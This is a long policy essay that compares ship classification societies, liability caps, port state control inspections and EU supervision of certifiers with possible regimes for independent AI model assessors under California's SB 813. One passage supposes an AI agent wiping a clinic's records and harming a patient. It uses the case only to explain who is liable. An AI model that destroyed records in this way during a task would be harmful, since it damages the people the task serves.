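- For loss of or damage to property, the cap can be no lower than €2 million.

Suppose a ferry sinks and a court orders the flag state to pay €60 million to the families of the dead. If the classification society was negligent but not grossly negligent, and its agreement with the state uses the lowest permitted cap, the society pays €4 million and taxpayers pay €56 million. If the society was grossly negligent and caused all of the harm, it pays the full €60 million. Lawyers for the state and the society will then argue about whether the negligence was gross, because that determines who pays the €56 million.

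These caps apply between the state and the society. They neither limit a victim's direct claim against the society nor give the victim a right to sue it. The directive also relies on someone first winning a case against a state, which may itself claim immunity abroad. Its design is still useful for AI, because a government that relied on private assessors could agree on a modest, insurable limit for ordinary mistakes and leave gross negligence uncapped.

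### Whether liability would make certifiers more honest

The argument for liability follows from the reputation model, because damages make the certifier pay for harm to people who could never have switched to another certifier.

Suppose an AI assessor has four clients, each paying it $5 million a year. One has a dangerous model and will leave if the assessor reports this. A false pass, if exposed, would cost the assessor a tenth of its income, or $2 million. Since failing the model would cost it $5 million, the assessor loses less by passing it, even if exposure is certain. Now suppose victims can sue for $40 million and would win half the time. Exposure then costs the assessor $22 million on average, so it loses less by failing the model whenever the chance of exposure is above about 23 percent.

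That calculation assumes that the assessor can pay. If it has only $4 million, losing the case would put it out of business. It would lose that money and $20 million of income, counting only one year. Exposure would then cost it about $13 million on average, and the threshold would rise to 38 percent. So liability can deter even an assessor with little money, but the victims would receive only a tenth of what the court awarded them. Compulsory insurance would compensate them properly, but it would preserve the deterrent only if insurers charged careless assessors more or refused to cover them.

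The argument against liability is that it also falls on honest certifiers. After a disaster, a court may find an assessor negligent for omitting a test that seemed optional at the time. Suppose an honest assessor expects a $2 million fee for examining a model and a 1 percent chance of being held liable for $1 billion of harm. Its expected cost is $10 million, so it should decline the work or charge far more. If the law capped its liability at $50 million, the expected cost would fall to $500,000 and it could accept the work.

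An assessor that stays in business may become defensive. It could fill its report with qualifications, answer only narrow questions or avoid looking where it might find problems. Classification societies already word their certificates carefully, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Such caution would be harmful in AI, where the most useful reports give an assessor's frank judgement on incomplete evidence.

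Liability for recklessness has evidently not driven classification societies out of business. Fourteen years after the French ruling in the Erika case, RINA is still operating and IACS still has twelve members. Whether societies could bear full liability for ordinary negligence is unknown, because most courts have not imposed it. There is also no good evidence that the ruling made surveys stricter, since regulators and the societies changed many other rules after the Erika sank.

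The stronger argument is for full liability for recklessness and capped, insured liability for negligence. The cap would have to be large relative to the assessor's income. For an assessor with $20 million of income, the EU's minimum of €2 million for property damage would barely affect the calculation above, but a cap of $40 million would change its result.

### How SB 813 treats a developer's audit

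California's lawmakers instead considered how an assessment should affect claims against the developer. An early draft of SB 813, the state's 2026 law on independent verification organisations, gave certified developers immunity from civil claims. A later draft replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted clause makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive" of the question of care.

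Suppose an AI agent wipes a clinic's records, which harms a patient, and the developer had passed an audit two months earlier. Under the early draft, the certificate would have blocked any claim within the scope of the immunity. Under the presumption, the patient could have pursued the claim, but would have had to produce evidence that the developer had been careless despite its certificate, which is difficult for an outsider when the company holds most of the evidence. Under the enacted clause, the court considers the audit together with everything else, including what the auditor didn't examine.

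The best argument for immunity was that it would have given developers a strong reason to submit to voluntary assessment. But it would also have made lenient assessors more valuable to them. If a developer expects to pay $200 million a year in damages, a certificate that removes those claims is worth up to $200 million a year, and an assessor who grants it more easily than its rivals can charge a fee that reflects that value. The enacted clause makes leniency less valuable, because a court can give a superficial audit very little weight.

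It is also close to how Spain's Supreme Court treated ABS's certificate for the Prestige in 2016. The judges held the ship's master criminally liable for the pollution. They reasoned that structural failure was likely in so old a ship, even if a society had certified it as fit to sail. They also mentioned that the ship had failed vetting by two major oil companies. The certificate carried some weight, but it did not excuse the master from considering what else he knew.

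### Who could sue an AI assessor

All three versions of the clause concern the developer's liability, not what the assessor owes to anyone, but they would have affected how often people sued the assessor. In shipping, claimants turned to classification societies largely because the law capped what the owner had to pay. A frontier developer is usually far richer than its assessor, so an injured person will normally sue the developer. Full immunity for developers would have left the assessor as one of the few parties still worth suing.

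Without a special rule, general law determines an assessor's liability in California. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a financial auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. Others can sue over a negligent misstatement if the auditor meant its report to guide them in a particular kind of transaction. An insurer that receives an AI assessor's report to help it decide whether to cover a developer might be able to sue, but a member of the public who reads the report online probably could not.

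*Bily* concerned investors who had lost money. Californian courts have been readier to help people with physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), an appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping after she slipped in new shoes that she had bought because they carried the magazine's seal of approval. Few people harmed by an AI system will have chosen it because of an assessor's report, so the case is of limited use to them. That could change if developers start putting assessors' marks in their advertisements.

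The developer may be the party most likely to sue the assessor. It has a contract with the assessor, it can afford lawyers, and a critical report could give it grounds to allege a breach of confidentiality or damage to its business. This is why the evaluators ask in their open letter for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. California lets defendants seek early dismissal of some claims that target speech on public issues, though an assessor that signed away its right to publish would be in a weaker position.

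Assessors have a reason to be lenient if developers can sue them over harsh reports but victims can't sue them over lenient ones. Protecting assessors from every lawsuit would remove that bias but leave careless work unpunished. A better rule would protect an assessor that reports an unwelcome finding honestly and within its confidentiality terms, but still hold it liable for recklessly passing a system.

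The enacted clause of SB 813 may also discipline auditors by opening their work to scrutiny in lawsuits. Once an audit is relevant evidence, a claimant's lawyers have a reason to demand the auditor's working papers, question its staff and hire their own expert to find what it missed. Judges may keep some of that material secret to protect the developer's technology. Even so, a careless audit should be more likely to be exposed, which should make a false pass riskier for the auditor, whether or not anybody can sue it.

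## Inspection by the states where ships call

Under port state control, government inspectors check visiting foreign ships against international conventions. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* describes this as a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. A lenient flag state may never inspect a ship itself. Port state control also checks the work of classification societies, because they issued many of the certificates that the inspectors read, and it is quicker than suing a society, which can take decades.

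### From crew conditions to the whole ship

Port states had the power to inspect foreign ships long before they made much use of it. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) traces this power to the 1929 version of SOLAS. In the Hague Memorandum of 1978, which dealt mainly with living and working conditions on board, eight northern European states agreed to coordinate their inspections.

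On 16 March 1978, shortly before the memorandum was due to take effect, the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge lists poor monitoring of the ship's technical condition and inadequate crew training among the causes. The memorandum dealt with crew conditions and would have done little about a failing steering gear. Public anger pushed European governments towards a broader agreement.

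After a conference on maritime safety in December 1980, the maritime authorities of 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) on 26 January 1982. It took effect that July. Classification societies and shipowners were very sceptical at first, according to the trade magazine SWZ Maritime. Inspectors initially enforced seven conventions (Paris MoU 2022). By 2018 they enforced 17 conventions and protocols, covering subjects such as crew training, ballast water and insurance for oil spills. The Paris MoU now has 27 active members, which cover Canada and most of coastal Europe. Russia has been suspended since May 2022.

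Each member originally aimed to inspect a quarter of the individual ships that called at its ports. Several countries could therefore inspect the same ship in one year while none inspected another. *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a briefing by the ship insurer UK P&I Club, describes the replacement, in which members share the work of inspecting every ship that visits the region, at intervals set by each ship's risk. This depends on a common database, where an inspector in Antwerp can see what a colleague found in Genoa.

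Eight more regional agreements followed between 1993 and 2005, covering Latin America, Asia and the Pacific, the Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean, West and Central Africa, the Black Sea and the Persian Gulf. The US Coast Guard runs its own inspections. An owner who avoids Europe will therefore still meet inspectors in most other places, though they may not be as strict.

### Why a port state may board a foreign ship

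A ship in a foreign port is in another country's territory, so its flag state no longer has exclusive authority over it. SOLAS lets the port country's inspectors check that the ship's certificates are valid. They must accept valid certificates unless they have "clear grounds for believing" that the ship doesn't substantially match them, in which case they may inspect further.

The Paris MoU is an agreement between maritime authorities, not a treaty, so it doesn't legally bind them. The European Union made the MoU's main provisions compulsory for EU members through Directive 2009/16, and MoU members outside the EU implement them through their own laws.

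The memorandum prevents flag states from exempting their ships from a convention by not ratifying it. Those ships must receive "no more favourable treatment" than others, according to the text in Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982). For example, if a ship's flag state has not joined the convention on ballast water, which aims to stop ships from carrying invasive species between seas, a Dutch inspector in Rotterdam still applies the convention's standards to it. European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024), which member states must apply from July 2027, also generally requires a more detailed inspection of ships whose flag states have not joined a convention.

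This rule makes international standards much more effective, because a convention applies even to ships whose governments never accepted it when those ships call at ports in countries that did. But each port state enforces only the conventions it has ratified, so the rule has no effect in the ports of a state that hasn't ratified the convention.

### One inspection, from risk profile to ban

A ship has a risk profile before an inspector goes aboard, and the Paris MoU's database recalculates it every day. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* sets out the points system, in which a ship with five or more points is high-risk.

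| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Chemical, gas or oil tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list of poor performers | 1 for "medium risk", 2 for anything worse |
| Classification society with a low or very low ranking | 1 |
| Managing company with a low or very low ranking | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

The system penalises a poor flag more heavily than a poor classification society. For example, a 22-year-old bulk carrier with Panama's flag, a good society and a good management company gets three points for its type and age, which makes it a standard-risk ship. If the owner moves it to Cameroon's flag, which is in the worst part of the black list, it gets two more points and becomes high-risk. If the owner keeps Panama's flag but switches to a low-ranked society, it gets only one more point and stays standard-risk.

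A high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last one in the region, a standard-risk ship after twelve months and a low-risk ship after 36. Inspectors may choose to come somewhat earlier. To count as low-risk, a ship of any age or type needs an IMO-audited flag on the white list, a high-ranked society that the EU recognises, a high-ranked company and no more than five deficiencies at any inspection in the past three years. An owner who chooses a good flag and society can thus save time in port, which helps those flags and societies attract customers.

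Some events make an inspection compulsory regardless of the usual interval between inspections. Pilots must also report apparent defects they notice while guiding a ship. Governments miss some inspections. The 2024 directive allows a member state to miss up to 10 percent of its compulsory inspections, or up to 40 percent if the number of ships needing inspection exceeds its agreed share of the region's inspections.

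Suppose that the bulk carrier arrives in Southampton with an inspection due. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, in *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025), describes what happens:

1. The inspector reads the certificates and checks that the crew has corrected any deficiencies left over from the last inspection. The inspector then looks at the ship's general condition, including the bridge, deck, engine room, galley and steering gear, and the cargo holds if they are accessible.
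2. If there are clear grounds to think that the ship, its equipment or its crew falls well short of a convention, the inspector examines them in more detail and may test how the crew carries out operations.
3. This ship needs an expanded inspection in any case, because it is a bulk carrier more than 12 years old. The inspector works through a longer list of areas, and the ship can't leave until the inspection is complete.
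4. The inspector gives the master a report that lists each deficiency. Most are minor enough for the ship to sail, sometimes on condition that the owner repairs them later.
5. If a deficiency is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the inspector detains the ship and notifies the flag state. The agency also notifies the classification society where appropriate.
6. The ship leaves once the hazard is gone. If the port can't do the repair, the agency may let the ship sail under conditions to the nearest suitable yard.

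The inspector has limited discretion at the fifth step. Damage from an accident on the way to port doesn't lead to detention if the owner has reported it and is dealing with it properly. An owner can appeal, and can claim compensation for an unjustified detention, but must prove the case. The ship remains detained in the meantime.

Under the memorandum, a ship is banned from every port in the region after its third detention within 36 months if its flag is black-listed, or within 24 months if its flag is on the grey list of middling flags. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve. A third lasts at least 24 months and becomes permanent unless the ship by then has a white-listed flag, a recognised society and a high-ranked company.

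A change of owner or flag doesn't end the ban, as the British notice makes explicit, whereas an owner can still escape a classification society or a flag state by switching to another. From July 2027 the EU will also ban repeatedly detained ships that fly the best-ranked flags, which the older rule exempted.

Bans are rare. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 45 in the three years to 2025. Of these, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to call at the agreed repair yard and one for sailing in defiance of a detention. The number of bans rose from 11 in 2023 to 19 in 2025. In 2025 inspectors found at least one deficiency in 60 percent of their 16,474 inspections and detained ships 688 times, a rate of 4.18 percent. Fire safety was the largest category, with about 17 percent of deficiencies.

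### How the Paris MoU ranks flags

Every year the Paris MoU places each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list. The placement depends on whether the flag's detentions differ from a fixed benchmark by more than chance would easily explain. Using the detention rate alone would be unfair to small fleets, because one unlucky detention in 30 inspections gives a rate of 3.3 percent.

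The calculation uses N, the number of inspections; p, the yardstick, which is 7 percent; and z, which is 1.645 and sets the level of certainty at 95 percent. The two limits are:

black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

Np is the expected number of detentions at a rate of exactly 7 percent. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number would typically differ from Np by chance. The 0.5 corrects for detentions coming in whole numbers.

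For a flag with 100 inspections, Np is 100 × 0.07 = 7. The standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.07 × 0.93, or about 2.55, which multiplied by 1.645 gives 4.2. The black limit is 7 + 0.5 + 4.2 = 11.7, and the white limit is 7 − 0.5 − 4.2 = 2.3. A flag with 12 or more detentions goes on the black list, one with 2 or fewer goes on the white list, and one with 3 to 11 goes on the grey list.

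This formula still produces the lists. The current ones run from 1 July 2026 to 6 July 2027 and contain 40 white, 19 grey and 10 black flags.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
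| India | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | Grey |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The Paris MoU sorts the worst flags by repeating the calculation with a yardstick of 10 percent, then 13, and so on. Cameroon's 44 detentions would have been significantly too many even with a yardstick of 25 percent.

A flag has to pass only a fairly modest test to get on the white list. Panama qualifies with a detention rate well above the average of about 4 percent, because its rate is far enough below the 7 percent yardstick to count. India's rate is less than half of Panama's, but India is on the grey list because 45 inspections are too few to show that a flag with even one detention is good. Panama returned to the white list in July 2026. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”* reports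 that it had spent several years on the grey list. St Kitts and Nevis is now on the black list, despite the improvement it reported after 2011.

The formula also does not adjust for the types of ship a flag has. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.78 percent of inspections and container ships in 1.98 percent. Suppose one flag has only general cargo ships, another has only container ships, and each has 1,000 inspections and the average detention rate for its type. The first would have about 68 detentions and the second about 20. The white limit for 1,000 inspections is 56, so the first flag would be grey and the second white, even if both governments supervised their ships equally well.

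A flag's rank can also differ between regions. Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* (2026), which covers Asia and the Pacific, puts Sierra Leone in the lowest category, with 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections (13.6 percent). In the Paris region it is rated grey, with 10 detentions in 172 inspections (5.8 percent). Sierra Leone's worse ships may operate in Asia, or inspectors there may be stricter. *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*, from the marine surveyors' institute IIMS, gives the Black Sea region's overall detention rate as 6.78 percent, the highest since 2007, which could also reflect either worse ships or stricter inspections.

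### How the Paris MoU ranks classification societies

The Paris MoU ranks classification societies in their role as recognised organisations, using the same formula but a yardstick of 2 percent instead of 7. It counts a detention against a society only if the inspector finds the society responsible for one of the defects that led to it. A society with 1,000 inspections reaches the top category with 12 or fewer such detentions and falls into the low category with 28 or more. The table includes societies with at least 60 inspections over three years.

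| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions counted against it | Rate | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
| Indian Register of Shipping | 259 | 4 | 1.5% | Medium |
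| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |

Of the 31 societies named, 11 are in the high category, 18 in the medium and two in the low. Nine of the twelve IACS members are in the high category, and the Croatian, Indian and Turkish members are in the medium. This is some of the better evidence that owner-paid certification can work, because government inspectors who are independent of the large societies rarely find a dangerous defect for which they hold those societies responsible.

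A society's detention rate is not conclusive evidence of its quality, because it depends heavily on whom inspectors blame. The societies listed for 2025 had about 100 detentions counted against them, compared with 688 in all. Much of the difference is reasonable, since a society isn't responsible for a fire door that the crew broke last week. But an inspector may not know whether corrosion was already there at the last survey, and may give the society the benefit of the doubt. Large societies also attract better owners, so a low rate partly reflects their clients.

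The top category also covers a wide range of performance. In 2025 inspectors attributed 46 dangerous defects to RINA, which had 23,909 certificates, and 10 to DNV, which had 53,064. RINA's rate per certificate was therefore about ten times DNV's, yet both rank as high performers. According to the annual report, the number of serious defects for which societies were responsible remains elevated, and the quality of some societies has measurably declined.

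The method will change on 6 July 2027. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* explains that inspectors will link each serious defect to a certificate instead of deciding who was to blame, and the detention will count against whichever society issued or endorsed that certificate. A society will rank high if its detention rate is below the overall average, low if it is at least twice the average, and medium in between. Special criteria will keep a society with few inspections from ranking low after a single detention.

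This will stop inspectors from excusing a society too readily, but it will also hold societies responsible for defects that arose after the surveyor left. The ranking can still be informative if those defects occur at similar rates in comparable fleets, but a society with an older fleet than its rivals will have a fair complaint.

Flags will move to high, medium and low lists at the same time, using a method that the Paris MoU describes as consistent with the new one for societies. If the thresholds are the same, Panama and Liberia would drop to the medium list, since their detention rates are above average. A drawback of comparing flags with the average is that if every flag's detention rate doubled, none would change category, whereas a fixed standard would move many of them down.

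### Whether inspections make ships safer

Inspections seem to have a large effect in Swedish records. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) examined 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration between 1996 and 2001. It found that a ship's age, type and flag helped to predict its number of deficiencies. In 874 repeated inspections, the number of deficiencies was 63 percent lower at the next inspection.

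Some of that fall must reflect real repairs, because owners have to fix the defects that inspectors list. But part of it could have happened without any repairs, because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a ship's condition never changes, but inspectors find eight deficiencies on half of their visits and two on the other half, depending on who comes and how long they stay. If the authorities re-inspect only after a visit that found eight, the next visit will find five on average, a fall of 38 percent with no repairs.

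The Swedish result could also be biased because the repeat inspections include only ships that came back to Sweden, and the owner of a neglected ship had a reason to stay away. But an inspector who knows that a ship had problems may search it more thoroughly the next time, which would hide some of the improvement. Inspections probably do make ships safer, but the 63 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

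Accidents are a better measure, since inspections are meant to prevent them. In *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, Knapp and Franses (2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with six years of accident records from three sources. They used logistic regression, which estimates how factors relate to the chance of an event. They could measure an effect of inspections on very serious accidents, but not on serious or less serious ones.

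Selection bias works in the opposite direction here. Inspectors concentrate on ships that are more likely to have accidents anyway, which could hide a benefit for less serious accidents. Incomplete records could also hide it, since a minor engine fire is more likely to go unrecorded than a sinking. But inspections may also have little effect on less serious accidents, because many come from mistakes on the bridge rather than defects an inspector could have found.

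A more convincing study would compare inspected ships with similar ships that inspectors didn't inspect for reasons unrelated to the ships' condition. The EU's rules may create such cases, because an inspection doesn't count as missed if the ship calls only at night. Researchers could compare later accidents among ships that arrived by day with those among ships that arrived at night, provided that owners of bad ships weren't choosing to arrive at night.

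### How much depends on the inspector

All of this assumes that inspectors everywhere mean the same thing by a deficiency. Graziano and colleagues tested this using 32,206 inspections in 25 European countries in 2014 and 2015. The share of inspections that found at least one deficiency ranged from 20 percent in one country to 69 percent in another. Two countries detained no ships, while one detained 11.8 percent of those it inspected.

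Some variation between countries is expected because different ships visit them, but large gaps remained after Graziano and colleagues allowed for the type of inspection and the ship's type, age and flag. Five countries were more than 40 percentage points less likely to find a deficiency in a similar ship than the country most likely to find one. The records identify countries only by code, so outsiders can't tell which were lenient.

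Larger inspection teams also detained a higher share of ships. Lone inspectors carried out 57 percent of inspections and detained 1.7 percent of the ships they inspected. Pairs detained 4.3 percent, and teams of three or more detained 13.8 percent. After the same adjustments, plus one for the country, a pair was 3.8 percentage points more likely than a lone inspector to detain a ship, and a larger team was 14 points more likely. Larger teams can check more in the same time, but an authority may also send more people to a ship it already suspects. Graziano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

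The inspectors' training made much less difference. Architects and engineers were about one percentage point more likely to take part in a detention than former deck officers. An authority that wants more consistent results would therefore probably gain more from setting how many inspectors it sends than from changing whom it recruits. The 2024 directive partly does this by requiring at least two inspectors for an expanded inspection wherever possible.

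These differences further weaken the Swedish evidence, because a ship that meets a strict inspector and then an average one will have a better record even if its condition hasn't changed. They also make a flag whose ships mostly visit strict countries rank worse than it should. And they give owners a reason to send poor ships to the countries least likely to detain them, a practice known as "port-shopping".

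The yearly detention rate doesn't show whether the system works either. It rose from 3.81 percent in 2023 to 4.18 percent in 2025, and the Paris MoU found no single type of defect that explained the rise. Ships may have become worse, but the rate would also rise if inspectors got better at choosing which ships to inspect. A very low rate would be ambiguous too, because it could mean that the system deters bad owners or that inspectors are careless.

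### An inspector whom neither the owner nor the flag state pays

Port state control acts as a check on classification societies mainly because its inspectors don't rely on clients for business. The memorandum bars them from having a commercial interest in the port or in the ships they inspect, and from working for a classification society. They are also independent of the flag state, so a register that wants to keep its customers happy can't pressure them.

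When an inspection ends in detention, the owner pays for it, and the ship can't leave until the bill is paid or guaranteed. Any financial incentive this gives the authority is therefore to be strict. An authority could abuse this by detaining sound ships for the fees, which is one reason the right to appeal matters. About 96 percent of inspections end without a detention, so there is little sign of widespread abuse.

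Port states also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because a strict port may lose traffic to a more lenient neighbour. The memorandum's preamble refers to the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. A regional agreement helps because neighbouring states have promised to apply the same rules, but the differences that Graziano and colleagues found suggest that this has only partly worked.

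Frequent inspections partly make up for the weakness of each one. The small society described earlier earns more by being honest only if the chance of exposure is above 4 percent. Suppose that a port inspection has only a 3 percent chance of exposing a ship that the society should have failed. Over the five years of a certificate, a standard-risk ship is inspected about five times, or once a year, and a high-risk ship about ten times, or once every six months. If the inspections are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the society is 14 percent for the standard-risk ship and 26 percent for the high-risk ship. Repeated inspections can therefore make honesty more profitable even when a single inspection would not.

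This works only for defects that an inspector can find. The places listed for an initial inspection don't include the ballast tanks, where the Erika had its worst corrosion. Port inspectors are better at catching problems they can see or find by asking the crew to operate equipment. Paris MoU (2026) reports that during a campaign in autumn 2025, inspectors generally found ships' ballast-water documents in order, but often found faulty equipment or crew who didn't know the procedures. The inspections revealed problems that certificates could not have, but they could not have replaced the thickness measurements of a proper survey.

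The inspector also has the advantage that a ship must come to port, because a cargo ship earns nothing until it unloads. While it is in port, the authorities can hold it without first winning a lawsuit or persuading its flag state. A detained ship loses income every day, so the owner has a reason to repair it quickly.

The Paris MoU's committee acknowledged in May 2026 that its inspections are of limited use against ships that deliberately avoid the region's ports. It is also preparing guidance on the growing number of ships that arrive with fraudulent registrations and certificates. A tanker carrying sanctioned oil to a buyer in Asia can pass within sight of the French coast, and French port inspectors will ordinarily have no chance to examine its hull.

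## Who supervises the certifiers

Port inspectors judge ships one at a time, but a government can also assess the classification societies that certify them. Under a system of recognition, the state accepts certificates only from societies it has vetted, and it can stop accepting them if a society no longer meets its conditions.

Recognition can make a certifier more honest, because clients who need recognized certificates have to leave a society that loses it, even if they liked its leniency. Suppose a society has 1,000 equal clients, and 30 percent of them need certificates that the EU accepts. If the EU withdrew recognition whenever it exposed a false pass, the society would lose at least 30 percent of its business. Giving a false pass to keep one client would then lose the society money on average if the chance of exposure was above about 0.33 percent. If the EU withdrew recognition after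 only one exposure in ten, the expected loss from exposure would fall to 3 percent of business, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 3.3 percent. The power to withdraw recognition therefore deters a society only if the society expects the supervisor to use it.

### Societies that supervise each other

IACS's *Charter* (2025) sets eleven criteria for membership. A society must, for example, publish its own rules in English and employ enough surveyors around the world for the size of its fleet. It must also follow the quality scheme IACS adopted in 1991. Independent certification bodies have audited members under the scheme only since 2010, according to IMO's *Trial for an independent assessment of the IACS Quality System Certification Scheme*.

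The scheme builds on ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, and adds requirements specific to classification. Such an audit mainly checks whether an organisation follows its own procedures. It could have caught one failure in the Erika case, when RINA's head office received the steel measurements for analysis only after the ship had returned to service. But checking the file would not reveal that a surveyor had recorded 14 mm for a plate that was 9 mm thick.

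The auditors also have a conflict of interest. According to IACS's *Quality Commitment*, each member selects its own auditor from the approved certification bodies, so a society can choose a lenient auditor much as a shipowner can choose a lenient society.

EU law responded by requiring the societies it recognises to set up an independent body by June 2011 to assess and certify their quality systems. A body called IQARB now appears to do this work. A certificate it issued to the Indian Register of Shipping, valid until March 2028, is based on observing the certification bodies apply the IACS scheme (IQARB, 2025). The surveyor inspects the ship, the certification body audits the surveyor's employer, and IQARB observes the certification body. Only the surveyor routinely examines the ship itself, which more auditors would do little to change.

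IACS can expel a member if three-quarters of the members entitled to vote agree, which means nine votes when all twelve can vote. Each society has one vote on this, whatever its size. The members have a reason to expel a bad society, since a scandal brings new regulation for all of them. But they are also its competitors, and could use membership to keep a rival out. IACS undertook to have a single class of membership in an EU competition case (*Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*). A society that IACS rejects or expels can appeal to a panel of three outsiders. The society picks one, the IACS Council picks another, and those two pick the chair, all from a list that the Council draws up.

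AI assessors could form a similar association, but expulsion would be difficult while there are so few of them. If it had four members and the same voting rule, all three others would have to agree to expel the fourth. They may know its staff well and may need its vote one day.

### The IMO code

In 2009 the EU urged its members to promote an IMO code for recognised organisations, which the IMO adopted in 2013. The code requires a flag state to assess a classification society before authorising it and to monitor its work afterwards.

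IMO doesn't license societies and can't ban them. If a flag state fails to act against a lenient society, the code gives nobody else the power to withdraw the authorisation that state gave it. The IACS quality scheme includes the code's requirements, so auditors apply them to IACS members even when a flag state does little. Supervision of societies outside IACS, where it probably matters most, depends much more on the flag state.

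### How the EU supervises classification societies

*Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* allows EU member states to authorise only societies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has recognised. The Commission reassesses each society at least every two years, together with the state that requested its recognition. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) supports this work, and its inspectors visit the societies' offices and the ships they class.

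The Commission may inspect ships as well as paperwork. It can choose ships at random, in service or under construction, whatever their flag. A society's contracts with shipowners must say that they will get a certificate only if they don't oppose the Commission's inspectors coming aboard. No contract may restrict the Commission's access to the information it needs. A government could copy this rule for AI quite easily, by recognising only assessors whose contracts let its own experts see the evidence behind a report.

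The regulation also sets conditions for independence. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a society, and neither the society nor its surveyors may certify ships for an owner with whom they have business, personal or family links. The society must not be "substantially dependent on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue". This last condition addresses the weakness in the reputation model, which is that a certifier with few clients has the most to lose by refusing one. The regulation gives no figure, but an assessor earning a quarter of its income from each of four AI developers would have trouble meeting this condition.

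If a society falls short, the Commission can take increasingly severe measures:

1. It orders the society to correct the problem by a deadline, with temporary protective measures if the danger is immediate.
2. It fines the society for serious or repeated failures, or for misleading the Commission, and can add further payments until the society does what it was told.
3. It withdraws recognition if the failures amount to an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment, or if the society obstructs assessments or doesn't pay its fines.

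Fines and penalty payments together can't exceed 5 percent of the society's average yearly turnover from the regulated work over the previous three years. A society that earns €400 million a year from this work can be made to pay at most €20 million. It would lose the same amount in a single year if a client that supplied 5 percent of that income left. A fine alone is therefore too small to make a society refuse its largest clients, though it could easily outweigh the fees from one small shipowner. The society must bear the fine itself, and it loses its recognition if it tries to insure against the fine or have someone else reimburse it.

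Withdrawal is a much greater threat, but it is hard to use against a large society. Suppose a society certifies 1,500 EU-flagged ships, its competitors need three surveyor-days to take over each one, and they can spare 50 surveyors. The transfers would take 90 working days, and ships waiting their turn would have to stop trading or keep sailing with certificates from a society that the Commission had just found unacceptable. AI would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because if a government removed one of a handful of competent assessors, there might be nobody else who could do that assessor's work.

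The public record does not show clearly how often the Commission has used these powers, and there seems to be no well-known case of a fine. A further regulation set out the detailed procedure for fines and withdrawal only in 2014. According to a European Parliament summary of the Commission's own review, the recognised societies had consistently scored between "fair" and "high" since 2009 on the criteria for deciding whether a society's performance is an unacceptable threat. These scores rely heavily on data from port inspections, where, as the previous section showed, inspectors attribute few dangerous defects to societies.

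A sanction may go unused because the threat of it works and societies fix problems as soon as the Commission orders them to, or because the Commission is reluctant to punish large European companies. The number of fines doesn't show which explanation is right. Random ship inspections would be better evidence, particularly if the Commission published how often its inspectors disagreed with the society's surveyor, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

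### The removal of the Russian register

The most prominent recent removal of a certifier had little to do with its surveys. On 11 March 2022, fifteen days after Russia invaded Ukraine, IACS withdrew the membership of the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping. IACS said that membership was "no longer tenable", citing legal advice and sanctions, including those of the United Kingdom, where it is based (Maritime London, *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS*, 2022).

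According to ENGINE's *International classification council revokes Russian membership* (2022), the Russian register had been a member for 50 years and said it was preparing an appeal. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's reply, *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022), argued that the decision broke the IACS Charter. A later change to the Charter gives this argument some support. In May 2025 IACS gave its Council the new function of deciding whether a member's status poses a significant risk to the association because of external factors such as sanctions. If the Council had clearly had this power in 2022, the change would hardly have been necessary. But an association based in London could not safely ignore British sanctions law, regardless of its Charter.

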